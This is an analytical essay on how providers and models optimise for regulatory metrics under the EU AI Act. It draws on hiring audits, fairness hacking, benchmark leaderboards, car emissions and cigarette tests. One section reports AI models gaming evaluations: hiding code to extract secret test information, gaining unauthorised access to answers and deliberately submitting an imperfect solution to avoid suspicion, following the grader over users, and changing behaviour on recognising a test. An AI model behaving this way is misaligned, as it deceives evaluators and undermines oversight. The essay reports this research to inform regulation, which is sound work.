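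*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider that follows harmonised standards may also avoid assessment by a notified body. Within Annex III, this matters only for biometric systems such as face recognition.

A pass mark also depends on the absolute value of a score, which is less stable than a ranking. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI, rankings of models held up when researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, but accuracy scores did not. If every model scores three points lower on new data, the ranking stays the same, but a model that passed with 92% could now fail.

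The test is also public once the Commission has cited the standard, so all providers can learn its metrics and methods, and consultants can sell help with passing it. The test data can stay secret only if someone other than the provider holds them.

Finally, a legal text changes slowly. EN 18286 took more than three years, and a developer may release several generations of a model in that time. A metric that suited the systems the drafters knew may suit later ones poorly, even if nobody games it. Researchers can abandon a benchmark at any time once it stops being useful, but a cited standard keeps its legal effect until the Commission withdraws or replaces the reference. This stability also helps companies plan ahead and lets buyers compare results from different years.

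### Tuning to a metric and choosing a flattering one

Providers can tune their systems to a metric fixed by a standard, but if the standard leaves the choice open, they can calculate several metrics and report the one that looks best. The original hiring program has equal true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups, but large gaps in selection rate and precision. A provider that measures bias by equalised odds can truthfully report no difference between the groups. The provider also chooses how to group the applicants and which test period to use. With four measures, three ways of grouping people and two periods, it could choose from 24 results for the same program.

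The two problems need different checks. Testing on fresh data will usually expose a score that came from a lucky selection, but not a flattering metric, because the program's error rates really are equal and will probably be equal again. To detect a flattering metric, an assessor has to calculate the metrics that the provider left out.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a related danger. Machine learning research mostly compares models with each other, but the Act requires evidence that a system is good enough for a particular use. They warn that compliance could default to the more superficial comparison between models, with little attention to why a metric suits the use or what harm errors might do.

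A standard could reduce both problems by requiring providers to report a minimum set of metrics, plus any others that their own risks call for. In the hiring example, shortlisting eight random people raises the impact ratio to 0.80, but it also raises group B's false-positive rate from 20% to about 29%. A report with all four measures would show both changes. The standard would have to require only that providers disclose the four measures, because a program can rarely equalise all of them.

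### When the concern is weaker

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider that considers a metric misleading can demonstrate compliance another way. This is practical for a large company with its own statisticians and lawyers, but less so for a startup that cannot afford to build its own case, or for a maker of face recognition that must apply the standards to avoid assessment by a notified body. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts that the standards will be "an obvious starting point for compliance". A provider may well follow a poor metric because that is the least risky choice.

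The essential requirement also still applies. Under Article 79 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), an authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk must evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. If a compliant system still presents a risk, the European Commission's *Article 82* requires the authority to act. The provider must then correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, even if a lucky test gave the system a high score.

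How much this deters gaming depends on whether anyone notices the harm. If authorities examine one system in 200 and catch half of the gamed systems they examine, even the maximum fine of €15 million would average €37,500 per gamed system, which a provider might accept as a business cost. A missed melanoma will often come to light when the patient falls ill, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program caused the rejection. The legal duty will therefore probably restrain makers of medical devices more than sellers of hiring software.

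The drafts whose content is public mostly describe processes, which give providers no common metric to optimise for. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend this kind of regulation for AI. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for uniform performance tests, so companies should instead have to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. They make an exception for AI that performs narrow, well-defined tasks. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, should still pass the standard test for brakes.

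Their argument is convincing for a law that covers AI in both lifts and CV screening. But it works only if assessors understand the evidence well enough to reject a poor choice of metric. Otherwise, providers will aim for complete documentation. An unofficial target may also emerge. If the first few notified bodies accept melanoma detectors with 90% recall, other manufacturers will probably aim for 90% too. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review), Cary Coglianese warns of "teaching to the test" but concedes that any type of regulation can be gamed.

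A flawed metric can still improve practice, which is the best reason not to give up on metrics. A provider that has never measured recall by age group will learn something from doing so, even with an imperfect test. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a metric as the goal plus an error and describes mathematically when raising the metric also advances the goal.

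If both parts follow a normal distribution and real quality varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the metric. When the two parts are independent, the expected goal at very high scores is roughly:

goal ≈ V(goal) / (V(goal) + V(error)) × score

V stands for variance, and both quantities are measured from their averages. If the variance of quality is four times that of the error, each extra point of score means about 0.8 points of real improvement. But among the top scorers, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero. The metric still leads to better systems but barely distinguishes between the best ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

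The outcome can be much worse if very large errors are more common than very high quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that rare, extreme errors can make further optimisation useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which such errors tend to go with low quality, and pushing the metric ever higher drives the goal to its minimum. These theoretical results concern unbounded scores, so they apply only loosely to percentages.

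The danger also grows with the number of models a provider tries. Suppose one melanoma detector in 1,000 has learned a shortcut, such as recognising the logo that a cancer clinic prints on its photographs. It scores 99% on a test with those photographs but is useless elsewhere. A provider that tries ten variants has about a 1% chance of producing such a detector. With 5,000 variants, the chance rises to about 99%, and the provider will choose that detector because it scores highest. A metric that is useful for comparing a handful of models can therefore be misleading when a company searches through thousands.

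## Evidence that developers and models optimise for the test

A company can have a misleadingly good test record for different reasons. It may exploit its knowledge of how the test works, which is gaming. It may pick the model that scored best without realising that part of the score was luck, which is unintended overfitting. Or it may break the rules, for example by never running the test or by hiding a bad result. These problems need different responses, because a better metric won't help if a company never runs the test, and a fine won't prevent an honest statistical mistake. Researchers can often measure how far a score exceeds real performance, but they rarely know what the company intended.

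### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a trial of a bias metric with legal force. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *AEDT FAQ*. Employers may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

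The law sets no minimum ratio, but American employers already have one in mind from the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law. But publishing a ratio below 0.8 can attract an investigation or a lawsuit, so employers have good reason to keep theirs above it.

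For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched in autumn 2023 for the documents the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

This may not be mass non-compliance, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score and an interview equal weight does not need an audit, but a competitor using the same software might. Outsiders cannot see the weights, so they can't tell a violation from an exemption, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the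 law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This seems more likely to reflect selective publication than fair tools. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the rule. Clients of several audit firms paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that, before their study began, took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

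An employer with a bad ratio may also save money by breaking the publication rule. Fines for doing so run to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more.

### A larger sample of audits

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The earlier study reported the percentage of individual ratios below 0.8, which was 2.3%. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one, which is fairly close to 53%. The larger sample also counts against the most cynical reading of the law, since many employers published unfavourable figures.

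The quality of the audits is a bigger worry. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few records. In some cases the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In others, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such results give no information about the tool, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

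In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group B, and the highest selection rate of any group is 45%. Group B's impact ratio is then 0.89. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their ethnicity. If they all belonged to group B, the ratio would be 0.59 if the tool rejected them all and 1.33 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all the applicants of unknown group belong to a single group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

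For tools that give scores, the law prescribes a metric that may not reflect how employers use the scores. The audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The impact ratio is then 0.85 for scoring above the median but 0.66 for scoring in the top 5%. An employer could comply fully with the law by publishing the ratio of 0.85, even though the ratio for its shortlists is 0.66.

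### Enforcement since 2025

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. According to a compliance guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city had missed, whereas the city had found one.

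The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. In August 2026, the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments for employers to watch. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees.

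The evidence from New York mostly shows non-compliance and selective publication. Nobody has shown that vendors tuned their tools to reach 0.8. A cluster of ratios just above 0.8 would be better evidence of tuning than the fact that few fall below it.

Much of this applies to hiring software under the AI Act. The Act puts the main duties on the provider, who knows the software better than an employer does. But it exempts tools that do not materially influence a decision, which leaves room for the same kind of argument about scope. And because providers do not have to publish their bias results, outside researchers could not repeat either study in Europe.

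### Bias reductions that vanish on new data

A company that tests its software honestly can still get the wrong answer. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes what happens when developers compare many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. The name is short for "discrimination-hacking" and comes from "p-hacking", in which scientists analyse data in many ways until a result looks significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

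The first experiment used four common types of model, trained on records from Boston with software meant to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. It used ten random splits of the records into training and test data. The table compares the average gap across all ten with the gap on the split that made logistic regression look best.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the flattering division |
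|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was by far the most unequal model on average but the least unequal on that division. A developer who ran the test once and happened to get that division would have chosen it in good faith.

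The same thing happened with a set of German credit records, where logistic regression had the largest average gap, 9.2 points, but only 0.8 points on its best division. Chance probably explains much of the difference here. The accuracy figures move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests test sets of about 200 people. With, say, 60 women, 140 men and an approval rate of 80%, the measured gap would have a standard error of about six points.

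More data would reduce that problem, but not the one in the second experiment, where Black and colleagues trained the models on records from urban Boston and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had looked fairest in the city, with a gap of 1.0 points, but its gap grew to 5.9, larger than the support vector machine's 2.7.

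Two experiments with four types of model show that d-hacking is easy, but they don't show that companies do it. The results matter for the Act because most providers of hiring software will choose the test data themselves and sell to employers whose applicants differ. Article 10 already requires data that fit the setting of use. Black and colleagues also want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis. The Act covers part of this by requiring "prior defined" metrics, but a provider could define the metric in advance and still try ten ways of splitting the data.

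### Manipulating a fairness audit

Companies can deliberately manipulate test results without changing the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to make an unfair program look fair and demonstrates both on real data sets. A company can pick a flattering metric, as in the earlier hiring example, or it can keep the metric and change which sensitive characteristics it includes in the analysis. For instance, the provider of the CV-ranking program could report results by sex and leave out age.

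Local Law 144 limits the first method by prescribing the metric, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it still lets a company leave certain periods out of the audit if the company discloses this. A company with eight quarters of records could drop the two worst. A careful reader would notice the omission but could not calculate the ratio for all eight quarters.

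Explanations are open to similar abuse. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how automated model-building software can search many models with similar predictive performance for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen beforehand. A provider might use this to find a model that appears to give little weight to an applicant's postcode. An assessor could easily accept such an explanation as evidence of fairness, although it is not a fairness audit.

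An independent auditor should make manipulation harder, but independence alone does not guarantee that it will. Gerchick and colleagues describe one New York auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, though clients whose tools failed may have chosen not to publish the results.

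These papers show that manipulation is possible and takes little effort, but they do not estimate how common it is. Most providers of Annex III systems would not need an auditor to approve such choices before sale.

### Training for a robustness benchmark

Robustness research measures more cleanly how much of an improvement is specific to the test. ImageNet-C is a popular benchmark of photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur and simulated weather. Developers often prepare for it by training on altered photographs, a technique called data augmentation. They leave out the exact alterations used in the benchmark to keep the test fair.

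Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. In one experiment, they trained models on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which look rather like motion blur. The models became much better at recognising motion-blurred images, even though none of the training images contained motion blur. Training on altered colours did not help.

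They then built a second benchmark to find out how far the gains extended. They made 30 new kinds of damage and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the difficulty so that a model with ordinary training made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The last column below shows each method's error reduction on the new benchmark, relative to ordinary training, divided by its reduction on ImageNet-C.

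| Training method | Errors, ImageNet-C | Errors, new benchmark | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian scored almost the same on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and almost all of its improvement came from resistance to similar noise. AugMix combines many different alterations and kept most of its gain on other kinds of damage. A standard that prescribed only the original 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C would have rated the two methods as equally good.

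A developer could also tune a model to such a list with a small number of examples of each disturbance. When Mintun and colleagues mixed one kind of noise into the training images, errors on that noise stayed low until its share of the mixture fell almost to zero.

This is overfitting by a research field, and there is no sign of bad faith. The developers had followed the accepted rule for keeping training and test data apart. However, all the methods in the table still beat ordinary training on the new benchmark. Of five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, three did better on the new benchmark, one was almost unchanged and one got slightly worse.

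*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach that "consistently improves robustness". This is compatible with the 2021 results, in which all the methods helped, but by very different amounts once the damage changed.

This is probably the laboratory evidence most relevant to the melanoma detector. If manufacturers trained the detector to handle the disturbances listed in a standard, some of the benefit would extend to similar faults in real cameras, but a new lens that distorts colours in an unlisted way might cause as many errors as before.

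### Private testing on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score. A top position brings a company a lot of publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions in private and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

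To measure what a company gains from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four competing models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance could easily explain the difference, and a company able to publish the higher score would have gained four places. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both plausible candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

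The differences are small in practice. On the usual scale for such ratings, users prefer a model with a 17-point lead in about 52% of direct comparisons, and one with a 38-point lead in about 55%. These differences have a large effect on the ranking because so many models have similar scores.

The gain from testing many versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Nobody outside the companies knows how the private versions scored, so the study cannot show how much Meta gained. Most of the lead researchers were at Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard, though they disclose this and explain their methods.

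It is fair to accuse the companies of deliberate selection here, although they broke none of the site's rules. A provider that holds its own test data under the Act could do the same more easily, because an assessor will see only the version the provider submits unless the documentation has to list the others.

### Leaked test data

A test also loses its value if the system was trained on the test data. Suppose a melanoma detector is right about 90% of new photographs, but 200 of the 1,000 photographs in its test were also in its training data. If it gets all 200 right, it will score about 92%. This overlap can happen by accident, for example when a clinic supplies the same photograph under two file names.

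Even training on questions that only resemble those in a test can raise scores a great deal. Companies with many models on Chatbot Arena receive the questions that users ask those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena data. Singh and colleagues also trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, with the total amount of training held fixed. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of questions. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

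The experiment measures the effect of access and does not show that any company trained its models this way. Learning from users' questions is legitimate if future users ask similar ones. The higher score is misleading when readers take it as a sign of general ability.

Some evidence points against widespread cheating. When researchers recreated the two image benchmarks mentioned earlier, the models' rankings stayed largely the same. If only some developers had relied heavily on leaked or memorised cases, their models' scores should have fallen further than the others'.

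Recent language models can also obtain test information while taking the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about a secret set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Anthropic also reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

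### Models that follow the grader

These cases raise the possibility that training itself teaches some models to aim for the score. Developers often improve language models through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by learning the intended task, or by learning to predict what the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Both usually lead to the same answers, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

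The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

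They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. In an early version, the copy whose documents described the grader as rewarding task completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Several checks support this interpretation. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been deliberately trained to please. In 14 coding evaluations where the invented documents concerned harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, the versions of o3 on average increasingly followed the grader over users and leadership as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

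The versions of o3 tested came from a training run without safety training, so the findings do not show how the o3 that the public used would behave. All the tasks involved coding, where graders are common and models may have learned most about them. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents affected the results.

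This can happen without any developer intending it, which makes it different from gaming in the usual sense. A company could train a model in good faith, see its scores rise and not know which of the two things the model had learned.

### Models that recognise a test

A related problem arises if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues taught the grader's preferences through documents partly because a capable model that read them in its instructions might recognise the experiment and change its behaviour. In one example they show, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. A naive evaluator would have recorded this as good behaviour.

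The researchers chose these transcripts by hand, so the transcripts show that models sometimes recognise tests, but not how often. Anthropic measured a related behaviour by looking for signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found them in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This does not mean that 5% of the results were misleading, because a model can be aware of a grader without changing its answer.

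Most high-risk systems probably cannot do anything like this. A conventional melanoma detector turns a photograph into a score and has no information about who will read that score. The realistic danger is that it learns a shortcut, as a pneumonia program did when it learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

A CV-ranking program built on a large language model is a more plausible candidate. If it recognised a paired test, in which two CVs differ only in the applicant's name, it could treat both names equally in the test and still rank real applicants differently by name. None of these experiments involved hiring software, so this is conjecture. An employer could check it by comparing the program's results on the test pairs with its decisions on real applications, where nothing indicates a test.

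## What happened when other product tests were fixed in law

No European AI standard that prescribes a metric has been in force long enough to show how companies respond to it. However, EU law has relied on laboratory tests of car emissions and cigarette smoke for decades, and researchers have measured how far the results differ from emissions when people drive the cars and smoke the cigarettes.

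### The NEDC and the growing gap

Until 2017, the official CO2 figure for a new car model came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The test had been in use since the early 1990s, according to CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim*. In a laboratory, a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and a lot of time stationary, while instruments measured the exhaust gases. CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel burnt, so the test also gave the official fuel consumption.

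The figure became much more important in 2009, when the EU set limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits applied only to the laboratory results.

Manufacturers could lawfully lower those results in several ways. They could start the test with a full battery, so the engine did not have to charge it, and declare a value up to 4% below the measured one. Some real improvements also worked better in the test than on the road. For example, a system that switches the engine off at standstill saves a lot of fuel in a test with long stops but almost none on a motorway.

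Researchers express the difference between the road and the laboratory as:

gap = (real-world emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the average gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. A car with an official figure of 120 g/km would have emitted about 125 g/km on the road with the 2001 gap and 164 g/km with the 2016 gap.

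The three work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that has published on the gap since 2012. It needed no laboratory access, because its main source was Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record how far they drive and how much fuel they buy. The drivers are volunteers and few use company cars, so the figures probably understate the gap for the whole fleet. The estimates also change with the data. In 2017 the ICCT put the gap at 42%, which Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* translated into €400 a year in extra fuel.

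Between 2009 and 2022, the official CO2 emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5%, but their emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%, according to ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024). That is a cut of 28 grams per kilometre in the laboratory and 10 grams on the road.

Tuning cars to the test, as Goodhart's law would predict, probably explains most of the gap's growth from 4% to 37% in 15 years. An unrealistic test would produce a gap even if carmakers ignored it, but that gap should stay about the same from year to year. Drivers may have begun to use more air conditioning or drive faster, but it is hard to believe that this caused such a large increase.

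### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen, by contrast, used a "defeat device", which both US and EU law prohibited. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

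Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first evidence in a study for the ICCT. They drove two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and recorded far higher nitrogen oxide emissions than in laboratory tests. The software could not hide these emissions on the road because it lowered them only when it detected laboratory test conditions.

Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, so it does not explain the gap in CO2. Prosecutors could pursue Volkswagen for the software, but a manufacturer that started its test with a full battery had broken no rule, and only a change to the test could stop this.

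The new European test was only partly a response to the scandal, although Clean Energy Wire (2024) presents it as one. The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules had already adopted the new procedure in 2014, and the scandal probably made the test harder to delay.

### A new test, and monitors in every car

The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) is still a laboratory test, but it is longer and faster than the NEDC and leaves manufacturers fewer choices. It became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. By then, the EU had based its CO2 limits on the old test for eight years.

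The ICCT expected the new test to halve the gap between laboratory and road CO2 emissions. It also warned of new loopholes and called for road tests of CO2 with a cap on the gap (CleanTechnica, *ICCT*, 2017). The EU already had such a cap for air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, measured with portable equipment on public roads, but CO2 limits still depended on laboratory tests.

At first the WLTP did better than expected. Earlier ICCT studies put the gap between official and real-world figures at about 8% for cars registered in 2018. Some of the improvement came from official figures rising closer to real-world values, which required no change to the cars.

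The switch to WLTP also gave manufacturers an incentive to record high emissions at first, because the EU set the later targets as percentage cuts from a WLTP starting point. With a 15% cut, a manufacturer that started at 110 g/km would have to reach 93.5 g/km, but if it raised its starting figure to 120, it would only have to reach 102. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) estimated in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that inflating the results by 10 g/km would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025.

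Fuel monitoring was the more important change. Since 2021, every new combustion or hybrid car has had to carry a device that records its lifetime fuel use and mileage. Workshops and inspectors read the device if the owner consents, some cars transmit the data wirelessly, and the European Environment Agency (EEA) publishes the results. According to the EEA, the Commission must by law use these results to check that the WLTP stays representative.

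The Commission's first results covered 600,000 cars, according to Auto Express. Petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, as reported in Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*. Díaz and colleagues later analysed about 7.8 million cars and weighted them to match new registrations:

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion cars and ordinary hybrids | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
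|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

When the ICCT published its 2024 report, the manufacturers' association ACEA reasonably objected that drivers' logs were "not fully representative" and that only on-board monitoring counted as official data (Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). But the logs give a gap of 11–12% for 2021 to 2023, well below the gap in the monitoring data, so the unofficial data had favoured the manufacturers.

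### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on petrol or diesel. Its official figure therefore depends on an assumption about how people drive, called the utility factor (UF), the share of distance covered in battery mode:

official CO2 = UF × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − UF) × CO2 in engine mode

T&E found that official estimates assumed plug-in hybrids were driven on electric power 84% of the time, while the monitors showed 27% (Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*). *Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, by Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, also puts the real share at around a quarter. If a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km in engine mode, the assumed share gives an official figure of 26 g/km, and the measured share gives 117 g/km.

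Those invented numbers are close to the real ones. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 24 g/km officially and 145 g/km on the road, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which is based on monitoring data from 220,000 cars. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km. The official figure for plug-in hybrids was 15% lower than for those registered a year earlier, while the real one was 5% higher.

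This required no cheating, since many owners rarely plug in their cars. But the formula makes plug-in hybrids very attractive to a manufacturer with a CO2 limit to meet. In *Good on Paper*, the pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl (2026) puts the penalty for missing the limit at €95 per car sold for each g/km of average excess. For a manufacturer over its limit, counting a plug-in hybrid at 24 g/km instead of 145 therefore saves up to about €11,500 per car.

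The error also makes the overall fall in emissions look larger than it was. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions of all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Without electric cars, the real reduction was 1%.

It has taken longer to correct the assumption than to find the error. According to Table.Media's *EU reassesses hybrid vehicle emissions* (2022), a committee of national experts agreed in July 2022 to revise the utility factor. The first correction began to apply in 2025. A second was due to apply to newly approved models from 29 November 2026, but the two together would not have closed the gap.

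European car manufacturers and suppliers opposed the further correction in a March 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). On 28 November, a day before the new values were due, the Commission proposed postponing them until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026)). The committee is due to vote on 8 December, and member states or the European Parliament may still object.

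The Commission argues that the freeze gives manufacturers time to invest and rewards longer electric ranges. A bigger battery allows more electric driving only if people charge it, and the 2024 figures on that are not encouraging. The Commission also promises regular updates from 2030, based on real driving. Potter points out in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that manufacturers will meanwhile plan their next models around the old values. If the freeze goes through, the full correction will come more than seven years after the committee first agreed that the formula was wrong.

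### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

EU law limits the smoke of one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. The 2014 Tobacco Products Directive also specifies how to measure them by referring to ISO standards, one for each substance and another for the accuracy of the results. In the test, a machine draws a 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette has burnt down to a set length.

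Many cigarette filters have a ring of tiny holes. When the machine draws a puff, fresh air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. If half of each puff is fresh air, the reading falls by roughly half. Smokers, however, cover the holes with their lips and fingers. They can also take larger or more frequent puffs if a cigarette gives them too little nicotine, whereas the machine follows a fixed programme.

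Cigarettes emit on average two to three times as much in actual use as in the ISO test, according to TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), so a cigarette measured at 9 mg of tar would give the smoker 18 to 27 mg. TabakNee is not a neutral source, since it belongs to the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, which has spent years in court over the test. But it reports that the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, has twice found that the ISO method grossly underestimates what smokers inhale, and that the Dutch ministry of health and the food safety authority agree in principle that the method is inadequate.

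The foundation prefers a method called Canadian Intense, in which the laboratory tapes over the holes and the machine takes larger puffs twice as often. A smoker who leaves some holes open will inhale less than this test measures, so the result is probably better as a cautious upper estimate than as an estimate of the average smoker's intake.

TabakNee calls the holes "cheating", and the result for the smoker is much the same as if they were. In the terms used here, though, they are closer to the full battery in the car test than to Volkswagen's software, because the manufacturers used the legally required method and the cigarettes did not work differently in the laboratory by detecting the test.

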